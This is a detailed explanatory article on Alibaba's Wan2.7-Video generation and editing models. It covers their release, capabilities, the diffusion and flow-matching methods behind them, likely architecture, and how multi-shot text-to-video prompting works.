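# Wan2.7-Video: Alibaba's Video Generation and Editing Model

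## The April 2026 release and how AI video models work

Wan2.7-Video is a set of four AI models that generate and edit short video clips. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released it on 3 April 2026. A user describes a scene in words, or supplies a picture, a clip or a recording, and gets back a few seconds of video, usually with sound. The models belong to Wan, Alibaba's family of image and video models, which dates back to 2023 according to the launch notice for Wan2.7-Image, a separate model for still pictures (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). Wan2.7-Image came out on 1 April, according to *Model releases*, the changelog of Qwen Cloud, a platform through which Alibaba offers its models.

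The company presented Wan2.7-Video as one "comprehensive video generation model", but in practice a user has to choose among four. Manila Bulletin's *Alibaba launches Wan2.7-Video and Wan2.7-Image* (2026) puts it more exactly and calls it a suite. Each model has its own name and its own job:

- The text-to-video model (wan2.7-t2v) makes a clip from a prompt, which is the written description or instruction that a user gives to a model. The user can add an audio file.
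- The image-to-video model (wan2.7-i2v) starts from a still image or a short clip, and the user can also give it a final frame to end on.
- The reference-to-video model (wan2.7-r2v) puts people, objects and voices from supplied material into a new scene.
- The editing model (wan2.7-videoedit) changes an existing clip according to a written instruction.

Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors* describes a suite that produces clips of 2 to 15 seconds at 720p or 1080p (the height of the picture in pixels) and accepts text, images, video and audio as input. No single model in the suite does all of this. In the developer documentation of late April 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation and editing models*, only the text-to-video and image-to-video models reach 15 seconds, while the reference-to-video and editing models stop at 10. The inputs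 also vary by model. Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-t2v* specifies that the text-to-video model takes text and audio but not images or video. Although the announcement lists both 15-second clips and image input, a filmmaker could not make a 15-second scene with a cast taken from reference photographs in one reference-to-video job.

People can use the models on Alibaba's websites or through an API, which lets other software send jobs to a model and collect the results. Each request specifies the model and includes the prompt. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan2.7-T2V API Reference* explains that because making video takes time, the service accepts only asynchronous jobs, in which the customer's program submits a job and retrieves the clip later. In January 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Wan text-to-video API reference* warned developers that features on the Wan website could differ from those of the API, so a claim about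 one may not be true of the other.

### What Alibaba claimed

Alibaba Cloud made three main claims in its announcement, the boldest of them about editing. It promised that creators could "modify any video dimension" with plain instructions, including actions, dialogue, appearance, scenes, styles and camera work. GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud releases Wan2.7-Video video generation model* repeats the company's examples. Some edits are local, such as removing a train from a shot or changing the colour of a building. Others change the whole clip, so that summer becomes late autumn while the people keep moving as before, or everything looks like it is made of felted wool. The most ambitious change what happens in the scene. A girl who sat on a sofa playing a game now stands to play it, or a person speaks new lines, with lips and voice to match.

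The second claim is that one prompt can produce "a fully realized storyboard". A storyboard is a shot-by-shot plan of a film, and a shot is a stretch of video between two cuts. Alibaba uses the word here to mean a multi-shot video, a single generated clip that contains several shots, with changes of angle and camera movements such as drone dives and full circles around a subject. But in the changelog, Qwen Cloud describes the reference-to-video model as working "from a single storyboard", meaning one that the user supplies.

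Alibaba promised consistency for up to five characters, each with a fixed look and its own voice. Consistency means that people, objects, places and voices stay the same across shots or clips, but descriptions of the promise differ in scope. GMT8 Press reported that features hold across several camera angles, which a single clip could satisfy. Alibaba Cloud wrote of "cross-video consistency", and Manila Bulletin described consistency across a whole "video project". Consistency across a project is much more demanding than consistency across camera angles, because a project may include dozens of clips made on different days.

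Alibaba supported these claims with demonstration clips. The same announcement cites blind tests in which people compared Wan2.7-Image's results with those of competitors, but it reports no tests of the video models. The clips show that a result is possible, but not how often an ordinary user would get one like it.

### From Wan2.1 to Wan2.7

Earlier versions of Wan already had much of what the announcement stressed. Alibaba released Wan2.1 in January 2025, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba Open Sources Video Generation Model Wanxiang 2.1, Performance Surpasses Sora* (2025), and published it with open weights in late February. Anyone may download open weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that a network learns in training) and run the model on their own machines. Alibaba (2025) released four such models, in sizes of 14 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*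 (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, dates the open-weight Wan2.2 to July and August 2025. Wan2.5 added sound. Wan2.6, which Alvinology's *Alibaba Launches Wan2.6 Series, Letting Creators Star in AI-Generated Videos* (2025) covered in December 2025, added stories told over several shots and a reference-to-video model that could reproduce a person's appearance and voice.

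The table gives the limits of the text-to-video models that Alibaba runs on its own servers.

| Version | Released | Longest clip | Resolution | Sound | Several shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | January 2025 | 5 s | 480p, 720p | no | no |
| Wan2.2 | July–August 2025 | 5 s | 480p, 1080p | no | no |
| Wan2.5 | second half of 2025 | 10 s | 480p, 720p, 1080p | yes | no |
| Wan2.6 | December 2025 | 15 s | 720p, 1080p | yes | yes |
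| Wan2.7 | April 2026 | 15 s | 720p, 1080p | yes | yes |

These measures did not change between the last two rows. The April 2026 release mainly added an editing model that follows written instructions and an image-to-video model that combines tasks that Alibaba had previously split across several models or not offered. Wan2.1 already had an editing model for silent clips of up to five seconds, and both Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 had models that generated silent video between a first and a last frame.

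Wan2.7-Video is no longer the newest model in its line. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported the launch of Wan3.0 on 24 August 2026 in *阿里视频生成大模型Wan3.0正式上线* (2026), and 第一财经 reported that HappyWan followed in December in *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布* (2026).

### How a diffusion model makes a clip

The Wan models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture or video step by step. *Wan* (2025), by Alibaba's Wan Team, describes the procedure in detail for Wan2.1. Alibaba may have changed parts of it since, but most current video generators use the same basic procedure.

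The process begins with compression, because raw video contains so much data. A clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels, which the Wan Team gives as a typical length for training at that size, contains about 224 million numbers, counting three colour values for every pixel. A network called the autoencoder shrinks the clip eightfold in both height and width and about fourfold in time. It keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position, or about 4.8 million in total. This compressed form is called the latent, and the main network works only on latents. The second half of the autoencoder, the decoder, turns a latent back into frames. Some detail is lost in the process. The Wan Team compared autoencoders on hair, faces, lettering and fast movement, and found that some of the others blurred or distorted the area around the lips.

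The main network learns by removing noise from training examples. The software mixes random noise into the latent of a real clip, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the clip remains. The network then predicts the direction in which the numbers must change to get from the noise to the clip, and the software corrects it according to how far off it was. The Wan Team repeated this with billions of images and videos.

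To make a new clip, the software starts from a latent that contains only noise. The network predicts a direction, the software moves the latent a short way along it, and the network predicts again from the slightly cleaner result. Broad layout and movement tend to settle in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones. *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how some versions of Wan2.2 divide the work between different parts of the network according to how noisy the input is. In Wan2.1 and models like it, the frames of a clip take shape together rather than one after another. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different clip each time unless the user reuses the same starting noise.

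Without a prompt, this process would produce an arbitrary plausible video. A text encoder, a network trained on language, converts the prompt into a series of numbers, which the main network uses at every step to steer the video toward what the prompt describes. This works because the main network was trained on clips paired with descriptions. The descriptions that came with images and videos from the web often lacked detail, so the Wan Team trained a separate model to write long ones that covered objects, actions, camera angle and style.

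That probably explains why Alibaba also offers prompt rewriting, an optional step in which a language model expands the user's prompt. A network trained on long, detailed captions has less information to work with when the prompt is only six words long. Qianwen, another of Alibaba's developer sites, recommends the step for multi-shot video, where it improves the descriptions of the shots. A full prompt looks more like a director's notes. One sample in Alibaba Cloud's *Wan 2.7* numbers its shots, and in the first the camera starts near the ground, moves forward over grassland and tilts upward as a cheetah comes in from the left. Prompt rewriting makes exact control and fair testing harder, because the video model then works from text that the user did not write.

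Images can also guide the process. Usually the software compresses the supplied image in the same way as a video frame and feeds it to the network along with the noise. The image serves as an existing part of the clip that the rest has to fit. Once the noise is gone, the decoder turns the finished latent into frames. Wan2.1's decoder does this in groups of at most four frames and carries some information from each group to the next so that no seams appear.

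### Why consistency over time is hard

A single image only has to be consistent within itself, but a video also has to be consistent from frame to frame. If a model generates one picture of a man with a scar on his left cheek, the scar could just as well have been on the right. In a video, once one frame shows it on the left, the others must too. Viewers quickly notice if the scar moves or the man's coat gains a button as he walks across the room, so a clip can fail even when each frame is a good picture.

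The amount of computation grows much faster than the number of frames. Wan2.1 uses a diffusion transformer, a network that relates all parts of the clip to each other, so a face at the end can depend on the face at the beginning. The network cuts the latent into small pieces and compares them in pairs. A still picture at 1280 by 720 gives 3,600 pieces, and an 81-frame clip gives 75,600. That is 21 times as many pieces, but about 440 times as many pairs. In training, long videos and high-resolution images slowed the work so much, and left memory for so few examples at a time, that learning became unstable. The Wan Team therefore started with small still images and added video and higher resolutions in stages.

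Finding suitable training footage is also difficult. The Wan Team sorted its videos by motion quality and threw out shaky recordings. It also excluded scenes with too many people or with subjects that block one another from view, such as crowded streets, because they harmed training. This removed footage that might help a network learn that a woman who passes behind a bus is the same woman when she reappears. How far later Wan models made up for this is unknown.

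Consistency is harder to maintain across a cut. Neighbouring frames within a shot are nearly alike, so the network can keep them mostly consistent by changing little from one to the next. After a cut from a wide view to a close-up, almost every pixel is different. The network must generate a face that fills the screen and matches one that was only 20 pixels high, while keeping the room, light and clothes consistent with the earlier view.

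Separate clips have no connection unless the user supplies one. Each job starts from fresh noise and retains nothing from the previous job, and a prompt such as "a woman in a red coat" fits any number of women. Reference material narrows the choice, as does using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, which Alibaba Cloud recommends for longer films. But a frame carries over only what is visible in it. If a character has just left the room or turned away from the camera, the model has to recreate their appearance from the prompt or a reference picture.

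Editing requires another kind of consistency, because the user can compare the result with the original clip. When a user asks the model to remove the train, it has to invent the track and trees that the train hid, keep them the same from frame to frame as the camera moves, and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

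## What is known about how the model is built

Alibaba has disclosed very little about how Wan2.7-Video works. Alibaba Cloud wrote in one sentence of its announcement that the company had trained the model on "aligned video edits" and that the model uses a "novel end-to-end architecture" to reconstruct content from written instructions and reference images. The company did not give the number of parameters or describe the network or the training footage.

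Alibaba did not define either phrase. An aligned video edit is most likely a pair of clips, from before and after an edit, whose frames match in time and position. A network could learn from many such pairs what an instruction changes and what it leaves alone. "End-to-end" usually means that one system goes directly from input to output, instead of a chain of separate tools that might find the train in a shot, cut it out and then fill in the background.

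Alibaba does not appear to have published a technical report on Wan2.7-Video, at least in English. *Causal Dioramas* (2026), a November paper on controllable video generation, cites Alibaba's press article instead. The company's Wan Team has published work on related products. *Wan-Image* (2026), released on 27 April, is a long report on Wan2.7-Image, and *WanPE* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), from September, describes the language model that rewrites prompts for Wan3.0. Neither paper explains the video network in Wan2.7, so the best available evidence is indirect and comes from older Wan models, the image model and a competitor's video model.

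### The 27-billion-parameter figure

Some websites give technical details that Alibaba never announced. AI API Playbook's *Wan-2.7 Text-to-Video API* says Wan2.7 has 27 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, in which a model contains several specialised networks and uses only some of them at a time. wan27video.pages.dev's *What Is Wan 2.7?* adds that 14 billion parameters are active. Wan2.2 has exactly the same numbers. Its release notes, titled *Wan* like the Wan2.1 report, describe two experts of about 14 billion parameters each, for a total of 27 billion with 14 billion active.

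Other details on these websites also match older models. AI API Playbook gives Wan2.7 a benchmark score that the Wan Team had published for Wan2.1 a year earlier. The other site mentions a 5-billion-parameter version for a consumer graphics card, which Wan2.2 has. Both sites call Wan2.7 open source, but Morphic's *Generación de video*, a vendor's page, says Alibaba's open Wan line ends with Wan2.2. The 27-billion figure almost certainly belongs to Wan2.2. Wan2.7 could have the same size or design, but these websites are not good evidence for that.

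### The parts of Wan2.1

Wan2.1 is the last general-purpose Wan video model for which the team published a full report. Its three main parts are an autoencoder, a text encoder and a diffusion transformer.

The autoencoder has 127 million parameters, compared with 14 billion in the larger of the two transformers. It compresses the first frame only in height and width, but it also compresses later frames in time, in groups of four. A still picture therefore counts as a one-frame video, which let the team train on pictures and clips together. The autoencoder is also causal, so later frames never affect how it compresses earlier ones. This lets the software process a long video a few frames at a time without running out of memory. The team trained the autoencoder first on still images, then on five-frame clips of 128 by 128 pixels, and finally on high-quality clips of various sizes. In the last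 stage, the team added a second network that was trained to distinguish reconstructed clips from real ones, which pushed the autoencoder toward sharper results.

The text encoder is umT5, an existing language network that handles both Chinese and English. It turns the prompt into a sequence of 512 tokens, the units into which such networks divide text or video. The Wan Team compared it with two general language models, Qwen2.5 and GLM-4, by training a small image generator with each, and the generator learned best with umT5. One likely reason is that Qwen2.5 and GLM-4 process text from left to right, so a word's representation depends only on the words before it, while umT5 relates every word to all the others. Qwen-VL, a model that handles both images and text, did about as well as umT5 but was larger. Such a model is attractive for editing because an instruction like "make the coat match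 the one in the picture" means little without the picture.

The diffusion transformer divides each frame of the latent into squares of two by two positions and turns each square into a token. It then passes the tokens through a series of layers (30 in the smaller version of Wan2.1). In every layer, each video token draws information from all the other video tokens and from the prompt's tokens, through an operation called attention. A small network, shared by all layers, adjusts each layer to the amount of noise that remains. Sharing this network reduced the parameter count by about a quarter. In the team's tests, using those parameters to add layers helped more than using them to give each layer its own network.

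### The training formula

Wan2.1 learns the direction from noise to clip through a method called flow matching. The software mixes the two according to a simple formula:

xₜ = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀

Here x₁ is the latent of the real clip, and x₀ is noise of the same shape, with every number drawn at random from a bell curve around zero. The number t lies between 0 and 1 and sets the mixture: at t = 0 there is only noise, and at t = 1 only the clip. The mixture itself is xₜ. As t increases, xₜ moves in a straight line from the noise to the clip, at a constant velocity:

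vₜ = x₁ − x₀

The network has to predict this velocity from the mixture. Its training error, or loss, is

Loss = average of ‖u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − vₜ‖²

Here u is the network's prediction, c is the encoded prompt, and θ stands for all the parameters that training adjusts. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true velocity across all the numbers in the latent. The formula averages this sum over clips with their prompts, random noise and values of t.

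If a number in the latent is −1 in the noise and 3 in the real clip, then at t = ¼ the mixture is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 0. The velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving at this velocity for the remaining ¾ of the way gives 0 + ¾ × 4 = 3, the value in the real clip.

When a user asks for a new clip, there is no x₁ to aim for. The same noisy latent could have come from many different clips, and a network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the directions toward those clips. Near the start, following that average in a single step would produce a blur, so the software needs many small steps, typically around 50 in Wan2.1. As the latent becomes clearer, fewer clips remain possible and the predictions become more definite.

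### Wan2.2's two experts

In Wan2.2, a high-noise expert handles the early denoising steps, which mostly settle the layout, and a low-noise expert takes over for the details. The choice of expert depends only on how noisy the latent is, and a single expert processes the whole clip at each step, whereas in mixture-of-experts language models the choice usually varies from token to token. Wan2.2 has about twice as many parameters as the larger version of Wan2.1, but each step takes about the same amount of computation.

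The software switches experts based on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is lowest at the start of generation. According to the Wan2.2 release notes, the switch happens at half the minimum ratio. This rule works if the team measured the ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the minimum is negative, but not on a linear scale, where the ratio never falls to half its minimum.

To test the design, the Wan Team compared four arrangements: Wan2.1 alone, Wan2.1 with either one of the new experts, and the two new experts together. The two new experts together had the lowest error on clips held back from training. The split may not explain all of the improvement, because the team also trained Wan2.2 on 65.6% more images and 83.2% more videos than Wan2.1.

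### What longer clips cost

Wan2.7's text-to-video and image-to-video models make clips of up to 15 seconds, three times the limit of Wan2.1. The Wan2.1 design shows why this is difficult. For a video of 1 + T frames, with height H and width W in pixels, the number of tokens is

(1 + T/4) × H/16 × W/16

The 4 is the compression in time. The 16 is the autoencoder's eightfold spatial compression multiplied by 2, because the transformer groups the result into two-by-two squares. An 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 has T = 80, which gives 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. At 16 frames per second, the rate of Wan2.1's training clips, the clip lasts about five seconds. A 15-second clip at the same resolution and frame rate has 241 frames, which gives 61 × 45 × 80 = 219,600 tokens.

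The longer clip has 2.9 times as many tokens. The cost of attention rises with the square of that number, to about 8.4 times. Other parts of the network handle each token separately, and their cost rises only 2.9 times. In *Wan*, the team gives the main cost of training the transformer as

L × (α · b · s · h² + β · b · s² · h)

where L is the number of layers, b the number of clips processed together, s the number of tokens per clip and h the count of numbers that represent each token. The constants α and β weight the two kinds of work. The second term, for attention, contains s², so it dominates once clips are long enough. At a million tokens, by the team's estimate, attention can take up to 95% of the training time.

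Higher resolution increases the number of tokens further. With Wan2.1's design, 15 seconds at 1920 by 1080 would need about 498,000 tokens (with the height rounded up to 1088, a multiple of 16), and attention would take about 43 times as much computation as for the five-second clip. Runware, which resells access to the model, lists the output at 30 frames per second on its *Wan2.7* page. If the network generated all of those frames, the clip would need more than 900,000 tokens. The Wan Team calculated that training the 14-billion-parameter model on one clip of a million tokens would take more than 8 terabytes of memory for intermediate results alone.

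These numbers illustrate the problem and do not describe Wan2.7. Alibaba has not published the model's compression, its attention method or the number of frames the network itself generates.

One known way to reduce the computation is to compress the video more. The 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 has an autoencoder that shrinks height and width sixteenfold, which leaves 880 tokens for each latent frame at 1280 by 704, compared with 3,600 in Wan2.1 at nearly the same size. Another way is to generate less of the video at full resolution. *SkyReels-V4* (2026), by the SkyReels Team at Skywork AI, describes a model that also reaches 15 seconds at 1080p, at 32 frames per second. Its main network generates the whole clip at low resolution, along with a few key frames at high resolution. A second network then enlarges the clip, using the key frames as a guide to detail, and adds frames to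 make the motion smoother. This second network also skips most of the comparisons between tokens by roughly estimating which blocks of the video matter to each other and computing full attention only for those, which cuts the computation needed for attention to about a third.

### How one network can generate and edit

A network needs only noise and a text prompt to generate a clip, but editing a clip also requires the original. Developers can supply the original to the network in different ways, and their choice affects what a user has to provide and what kinds of edits are possible.

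The earlier Wan2.1 image-to-video model places the user's image in the first frame of an otherwise empty video and compresses the result. It adds a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which frames to preserve and which to generate. It then stacks the noise, the compressed image and the mask, so that each position in the latent holds 36 numbers instead of 16. Changing the mask gives the network a different task, such as continuing a clip when the opening frames are preserved or filling in the middle when both ends are. The team trained one network on all these tasks before refining it for each.

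To represent people's faces, the Wan Team placed pictures of them in extra frames before the video. It decided against face-recognition networks, which summarise a face as a list of numbers, because these can miss features such as scars. Because the pictures themselves are in the sequence, the video tokens can attend to every visible detail.

Alibaba combined both ideas in 2025 in a system for generating and editing video. Jiang, Han and colleagues, in *VACE*, described every job as a set of three inputs: a text, a sequence of frames and a sequence of masks. Here a one in the mask means "change this pixel" and a zero means "keep it". The same network does different jobs depending on what the frames and masks contain:

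| Job | Frames supplied | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Make a clip from text | blank frames | change everything |
| Put a person or object in a new clip | reference pictures, then blank frames | keep the pictures, change the rest |
| Remake a whole clip | the input video | change everything |
| Edit part of a clip | the source clip | change only the marked area |

Users can also combine jobs. For example, to replace a dog with a particular cat, they supply a picture of the cat, the source clip and a mask over the dog.

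Before the frames reach the transformer, the software uses the mask to separate them into two videos, one with the pixels to change and one with the pixels to keep. The autoencoder compresses both, and the software combines them with the mask into what Jiang and colleagues call context tokens. They tried two ways to connect these tokens to the video model. In one, they added the context tokens to the noisy video tokens and retrained the whole network. In the other, they left the original network unchanged and copied some of its layers to process the context tokens and pass the results to the original layers. The second version learned faster, and developers can attach it to an existing video model or remove it.

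VACE needs no collection of finished edits for training. The researchers used other software to outline objects in ordinary videos, then hid those objects and used the original videos as the correct answers. One drawback is that a person or another program has to mark the area to change. The prompts in the published VACE examples also differ from the instructions Alibaba promises for Wan2.7. They describe the finished scene at length and contain no commands such as "remove the train". To remake a whole clip, VACE mainly uses simplified versions of it, such as outlines, body poses or a map of distances from the camera, which preserve its structure but discard most of its appearance.

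The SkyReels Team's model takes the source video as input alongside the video it is generating. At each position in the latent, it places the noisy values of the new video next to the clean values of the source and a mask marking the parts to preserve. This closely resembles Wan2.1's method for images, but the mask can cover any area in any frame. Reference images and clips go before the new video in the sequence, with negative time positions to distinguish them from its frames. A language model that also processes images and video encodes the prompt together with the references, so a user can ask for the person in one picture to appear in the style of another.

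Unlike VACE, the SkyReels-V4 model was trained partly on artificial edits. *SkyReels-V4* explains that matched pairs of edited and unedited videos do not exist in real footage, so the team made them with software for outlining objects, editing models and other generators. If Alibaba's "aligned video edits" are pairs of this kind, the company probably had to make many of them artificially too. A model trained on such pairs can also learn the mistakes of the tools that made them.

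Alibaba has not described how Wan2.7 handles sound. SkyReels-V4 uses two networks of the same design, one for video and one for audio, which exchange information in every layer. A five-second clip has 21 latent frames but 218 audio tokens, so the software stretches one timescale to match the other and keep words in sync with lip movements. When a user edits a clip, SkyReels-V4 generates the sound from scratch. Alibaba says Wan2.7 can change a line of dialogue while keeping the speaker's voice, which would require the original voice as an additional input.

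### What Wan2.7 might use

The design of Wan2.7-Video can only be inferred, but the evidence favours a network that receives the clean source clip alongside the noisy new one, without a mask from the user. Alibaba's announcement describes edits by written instruction and mentions no masks. Many of its examples would also be hard to mask. Turning summer into late autumn changes nearly every pixel, yet the people must keep their faces and movements. When a seated girl stands up, the area to change depends on where she will be once she is standing. Training on pairs of source and edited clips would suit both cases, because the network could learn from them which parts an instruction affects.

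The image model from the same month, Wan2.7-Image, provides the most direct support. *Wan-Image* explains that for editing, the model feeds the clean tokens of the original picture into the diffusion transformer along with the noisy tokens of the new one. It labels the clean tokens as noise-free, so the network treats them as fixed information and preserves their structure and content. Wan2.7-Image also has a prompt rewriter that splits a request based on a reference picture into what should stay the same and what should differ. Both techniques could carry over to video, but Alibaba has not confirmed using either in Wan2.7-Video.

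If the editing model treats the source clip as additional tokens, that could explain why its limit is ten seconds rather than 15. At Wan2.1's settings, a ten-second clip at 1280 by 720 has 147,600 tokens. Adding the source doubles this to 295,200, while a 15-second clip made from text has only 219,600. Stacking the source and the new clip at the same positions, as SkyReels-V4 does, would avoid the extra tokens. But Alibaba has given no reason for the ten-second limit, which could have more to do with price or quality.

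Wan2.7-Video may still descend from VACE, which Alibaba also developed. Masks would still be a natural way to fix the first or last frame of a clip, and a language model could find the area that an instruction refers to and draw the mask without the user's help. However, such a chain of tools would fit poorly with the description "end-to-end". It is also unknown whether the four models in Wan2.7-Video are separate networks or versions of one, since a company can sell one network under several names.

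## Text-to-video: several shots from one prompt

The text-to-video model takes the fewest inputs of the four models, a prompt and an optional audio file. Alibaba demonstrates it with a 15-second detective story in five shots. Qianwen publishes the prompt in English, and Alibaba Cloud uses a Chinese version in its API reference.

### The detective story

The prompt opens with the genre, a "thrilling detective chase story", and then lists the shots. Each shot has a number, a start and end time, a shot size (how closely the camera frames its subject) and a sentence describing the action. The first begins "Shot 1 [0-3 s]: Wide shot of a rainy New York street".

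| Time | Shot size | What the prompt describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 s | wide | A detective in a black trench coat walks briskly down the street at night, under flickering neon | His face and age, and who else is on the street |
| 3–6 s | medium | He enters an old building, his coat soaked, and the door slowly closes behind him | Whether the camera is inside or outside |
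| 6–9 s | close-up | His eyes are determined, he frowns slightly, and sirens wail in the distance | Where he is standing |
| 9–12 s | medium | He moves carefully down a dim hallway with a flashlight | What the hallway looks like |
| 12–15 s | close-up | He finds a key clue, and his face lights up | What the clue is |

The prompt doesn't describe the detective's face, so the model has to generate one that is small in the wide shot and make it match the close-up that starts six seconds into the clip. The prompt also doesn't say that the coat, soaked in the second shot, should still be wet in the fourth, or that the hallway should look like part of the building he entered.

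The detective prompt also leaves out camera movement. Alibaba Cloud's user guide has a cheetah prompt, now used there with Wan3.0, that instead concentrates on the camera. Its five numbered shots have no times, and the camera tracks right alongside the animal, swings into a slight arc and then zooms in. Several of these shots continue the movement of the one before, so they could be read as stages of a single take. A user has room to combine the two styles, because the detective prompt uses only about 700 of the 5,000 characters allowed, and its Chinese version about a third as many.

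Besides the prompt, Qianwen's version of the request specifies 1080p, a widescreen picture, prompt rewriting and a length of 15 seconds. The default length is five seconds, so a user who left that setting out would be asking for a five-second clip with a 15-second timetable. Alibaba does not explain what the model does in that case.

According to Alibaba Cloud, a job usually takes one to five minutes. The customer's program receives a job number, checks the status about every 15 seconds, and then gets a video link that expires after 24 hours. A sample reply in the API reference shows a ten-second clip that took 4 minutes and 40 seconds to make, but the sample is dated September 2025, months before Wan2.7 came out, so it doesn't show how fast the new model is.

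Qianwen shows a finished clip beside the detective prompt but does not specify how many attempts the clip took or which model made it. The model is unclear because one code sample below the clip sends the prompt to Wan2.7 and another sends it to Wan2.6.

### Telling the model where to cut

Multi-shot video arrived with Wan2.6 on 16 December 2025, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates* (2026). To get it, developers had to set a separate parameter, shot_type, to "multi" and keep prompt rewriting on. Wan2.7 takes the shot structure from the prompt and ignores shot_type. In its API reference, Alibaba Cloud distinguishes three cases:

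- For one continuous shot, the user writes "Generate a single-shot video".
- For several shots, the user writes "Generate a multi-shot video" or describes the shots with times, as in the detective story.
- If the prompt does neither, the model chooses between one shot and several according to the content.

The last case is the least predictable. Another example in the API reference describes a cartoon cat in golden armour who sits on a warhorse at the edge of a cliff and recites a poem, while an endless army of mice charges below. The prompt has no instruction about shots, so either a single wide view or a series of cuts between the cat's face and the mice would fit it. A user who wants one or the other has to specify it in the prompt.

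Timed shot lists predate Wan2.7. Alibaba's sample code for Wan2.6 uses the same detective prompt, including the times. In Wan2.7, however, the prompt also determines whether there are any cuts. This is simpler for someone typing prompts on a website, but it has drawbacks for developers. Software that used to set a fixed value now has to add a sentence to every prompt, and a shot_type left over from an older program has no effect.

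Shots can differ in length. Qianwen's second example, a ten-second tour of a garden in a futuristic city, has two shots of two seconds and two of three seconds. Alibaba has not published how closely the cuts follow the requested times, so an editor fitting a clip to existing music would need to check them. At 30 frames per second, for example, the first cut in the detective story should come after frame 90.

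### What prompt rewriting costs

Prompt rewriting is on by default. Alibaba Cloud says that rewriting significantly improves the results of short prompts but slows the job, and gives no figures for either effect.

Prompt rewriting helps more when the prompt leaves more out. One sample prompt in the API reference, "A little cat running in the moonlight", gives no setting, camera angle or sound, so the language model can add a lot. The detective prompt already covers most of these, so rewriting it helps less and carries more risk. The language model could give the detective a hat, add a camera movement or turn a medium shot into a closer one.

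The user cannot check whether it did, because the service returns the original prompt with the finished video but not the rewritten one. If the detective appears in a hat, the user cannot tell whether the hat came from the rewritten prompt or from the video model.

Turning rewriting off settles that question. Wan2.7 no longer requires rewriting for multi-shot video, as Wan2.6 did, although Qianwen still recommends it. A user who wants both detail and control can expand the prompt with any language model, correct the result by hand and submit it with rewriting off.

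The API also accepts a negative prompt, a separate text of up to 500 characters that lists what should not appear. Alibaba Cloud's example asks for a kitten in the moonlight and excludes flowers. In the detective example, a user could exclude hats, which may make either model less likely to add one.

### Supplied and generated sound

If the user doesn't supply an audio file, the model generates its own soundtrack. The API reference mentions only background music and sound effects, but Alibaba Cloud's user guide also includes voices. Users can request particular sounds in the prompt, such as the sirens in the detective's third shot. The cheetah prompt specifies an orchestral score that builds, then drops away to leave only the sounds of the scene.

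If the user supplies a recording, the model uses it to generate the picture, and characters' mouths move in time with the speech. The API reference gives the cat general's prompt twice, once with a recording named after the poem and once without a recording. The prompt includes the words of the poem both times.

The service accepts only one audio file, so users have to mix speech and music beforehand. The file must be a WAV or MP3 of 2 to 30 seconds and at most 15 megabytes. If it is longer than the video clip, which can last at most 15 seconds, the service uses the beginning and discards the rest.

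A recording that is too short causes a more noticeable problem, because the model does not generate sound to fill the gap. If a user added ten seconds of narration to the detective story, the clip would go silent one second into the hallway shot and stay silent while the detective finds the clue. To avoid this, the user would have to extend the file to 15 seconds, perhaps with the sound of rain, before submitting the job.

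### Limits and repeated runs

The text-to-video model makes clips of 2 to 15 seconds, in whole seconds. The service automatically cuts off prompts at 5,000 characters, so an overlong shot list would lose its last shots.

The model generates video in five aspect ratios: widescreen (16:9), vertical for phones (9:16), square (1:1), and the older television shape, either horizontal (4:3) or vertical (3:4). The 720p and 1080p settings determine the approximate number of pixels, not the height. At 1080p, a widescreen clip is 1920 by 1080 and a square one is 1440 by 1440, so both have 2,073,600 pixels.

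Each job returns one clip, so a user who wants to choose among several takes has to submit several jobs. Alibaba Cloud recommends fixing the seed, a number that normally sets the starting noise, to make results more repeatable. It warns that they may still differ because generation is probabilistic. Prompt rewriting could add to the variation, because a language model may word the same request differently each time.

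This makes it hard to improve a prompt by trial and error. If a user changes "walking briskly" to "running" and the street looks different too, the new word may not be the cause. To find out what the new word changes, the user would need to run both prompts several times and compare the videos.

### The version of 12 June 2026

The Chinese detective prompt in the API reference goes to wan2.7-t2v-2026-06-12, a snapshot, or dated version, of a model. Companies usually publish snapshots so that developers can keep using one version while the main model changes.

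Alibaba has not documented any difference between this snapshot and the April release. The 1 July 2026 entry in Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* (2026) repeats the 3 April description word for word and adds only the snapshot date. The limits on prompt length, duration and resolution are the same. According to Qwen Cloud, an earlier snapshot from 25 April has the same capabilities as the original.

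The model itself may still have changed, but Alibaba does report improvements in snapshots of other models, and it reported none for the June video model. For example, Alibaba wrote in its release log that the April version of its language model Qwen3.5-Plus was better at coding than the February version. The examples in Alibaba's API reference call the June snapshot of the video model, while the user guide recommends the April one.

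### Who writes the storyboard?

In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud promised that the model creates a storyboard from a single prompt and turns "simple inputs" into dramatic storylines. The detective example supports a weaker claim, that the model can turn a written storyboard into video. The user's prompt already specified the number of shots, their order, their length and how close the camera gets.

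A short prompt with no shot list would be a better test. According to the documentation, the model can choose to use several shots on its own, and prompt rewriting can add detail. But all of Alibaba's multi-shot examples for Wan2.7's text-to-video model spell out the shots in the prompt. Qwen Cloud's list of what was new in this model in April also mentions only resolution options and aspect ratios, not multi-shot generation.

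Even when the model plans the shots, the user sees only the finished clip, not a shot list they could correct first. Film-makers draw storyboards because changing a drawing is cheaper than filming a scene again. If the close-up of the detective's eyes is wrong, the user can rewrite that line and run the job again, but the model will remake all five shots and may not reproduce the good ones. The user can instead repair the clip with the editing model.

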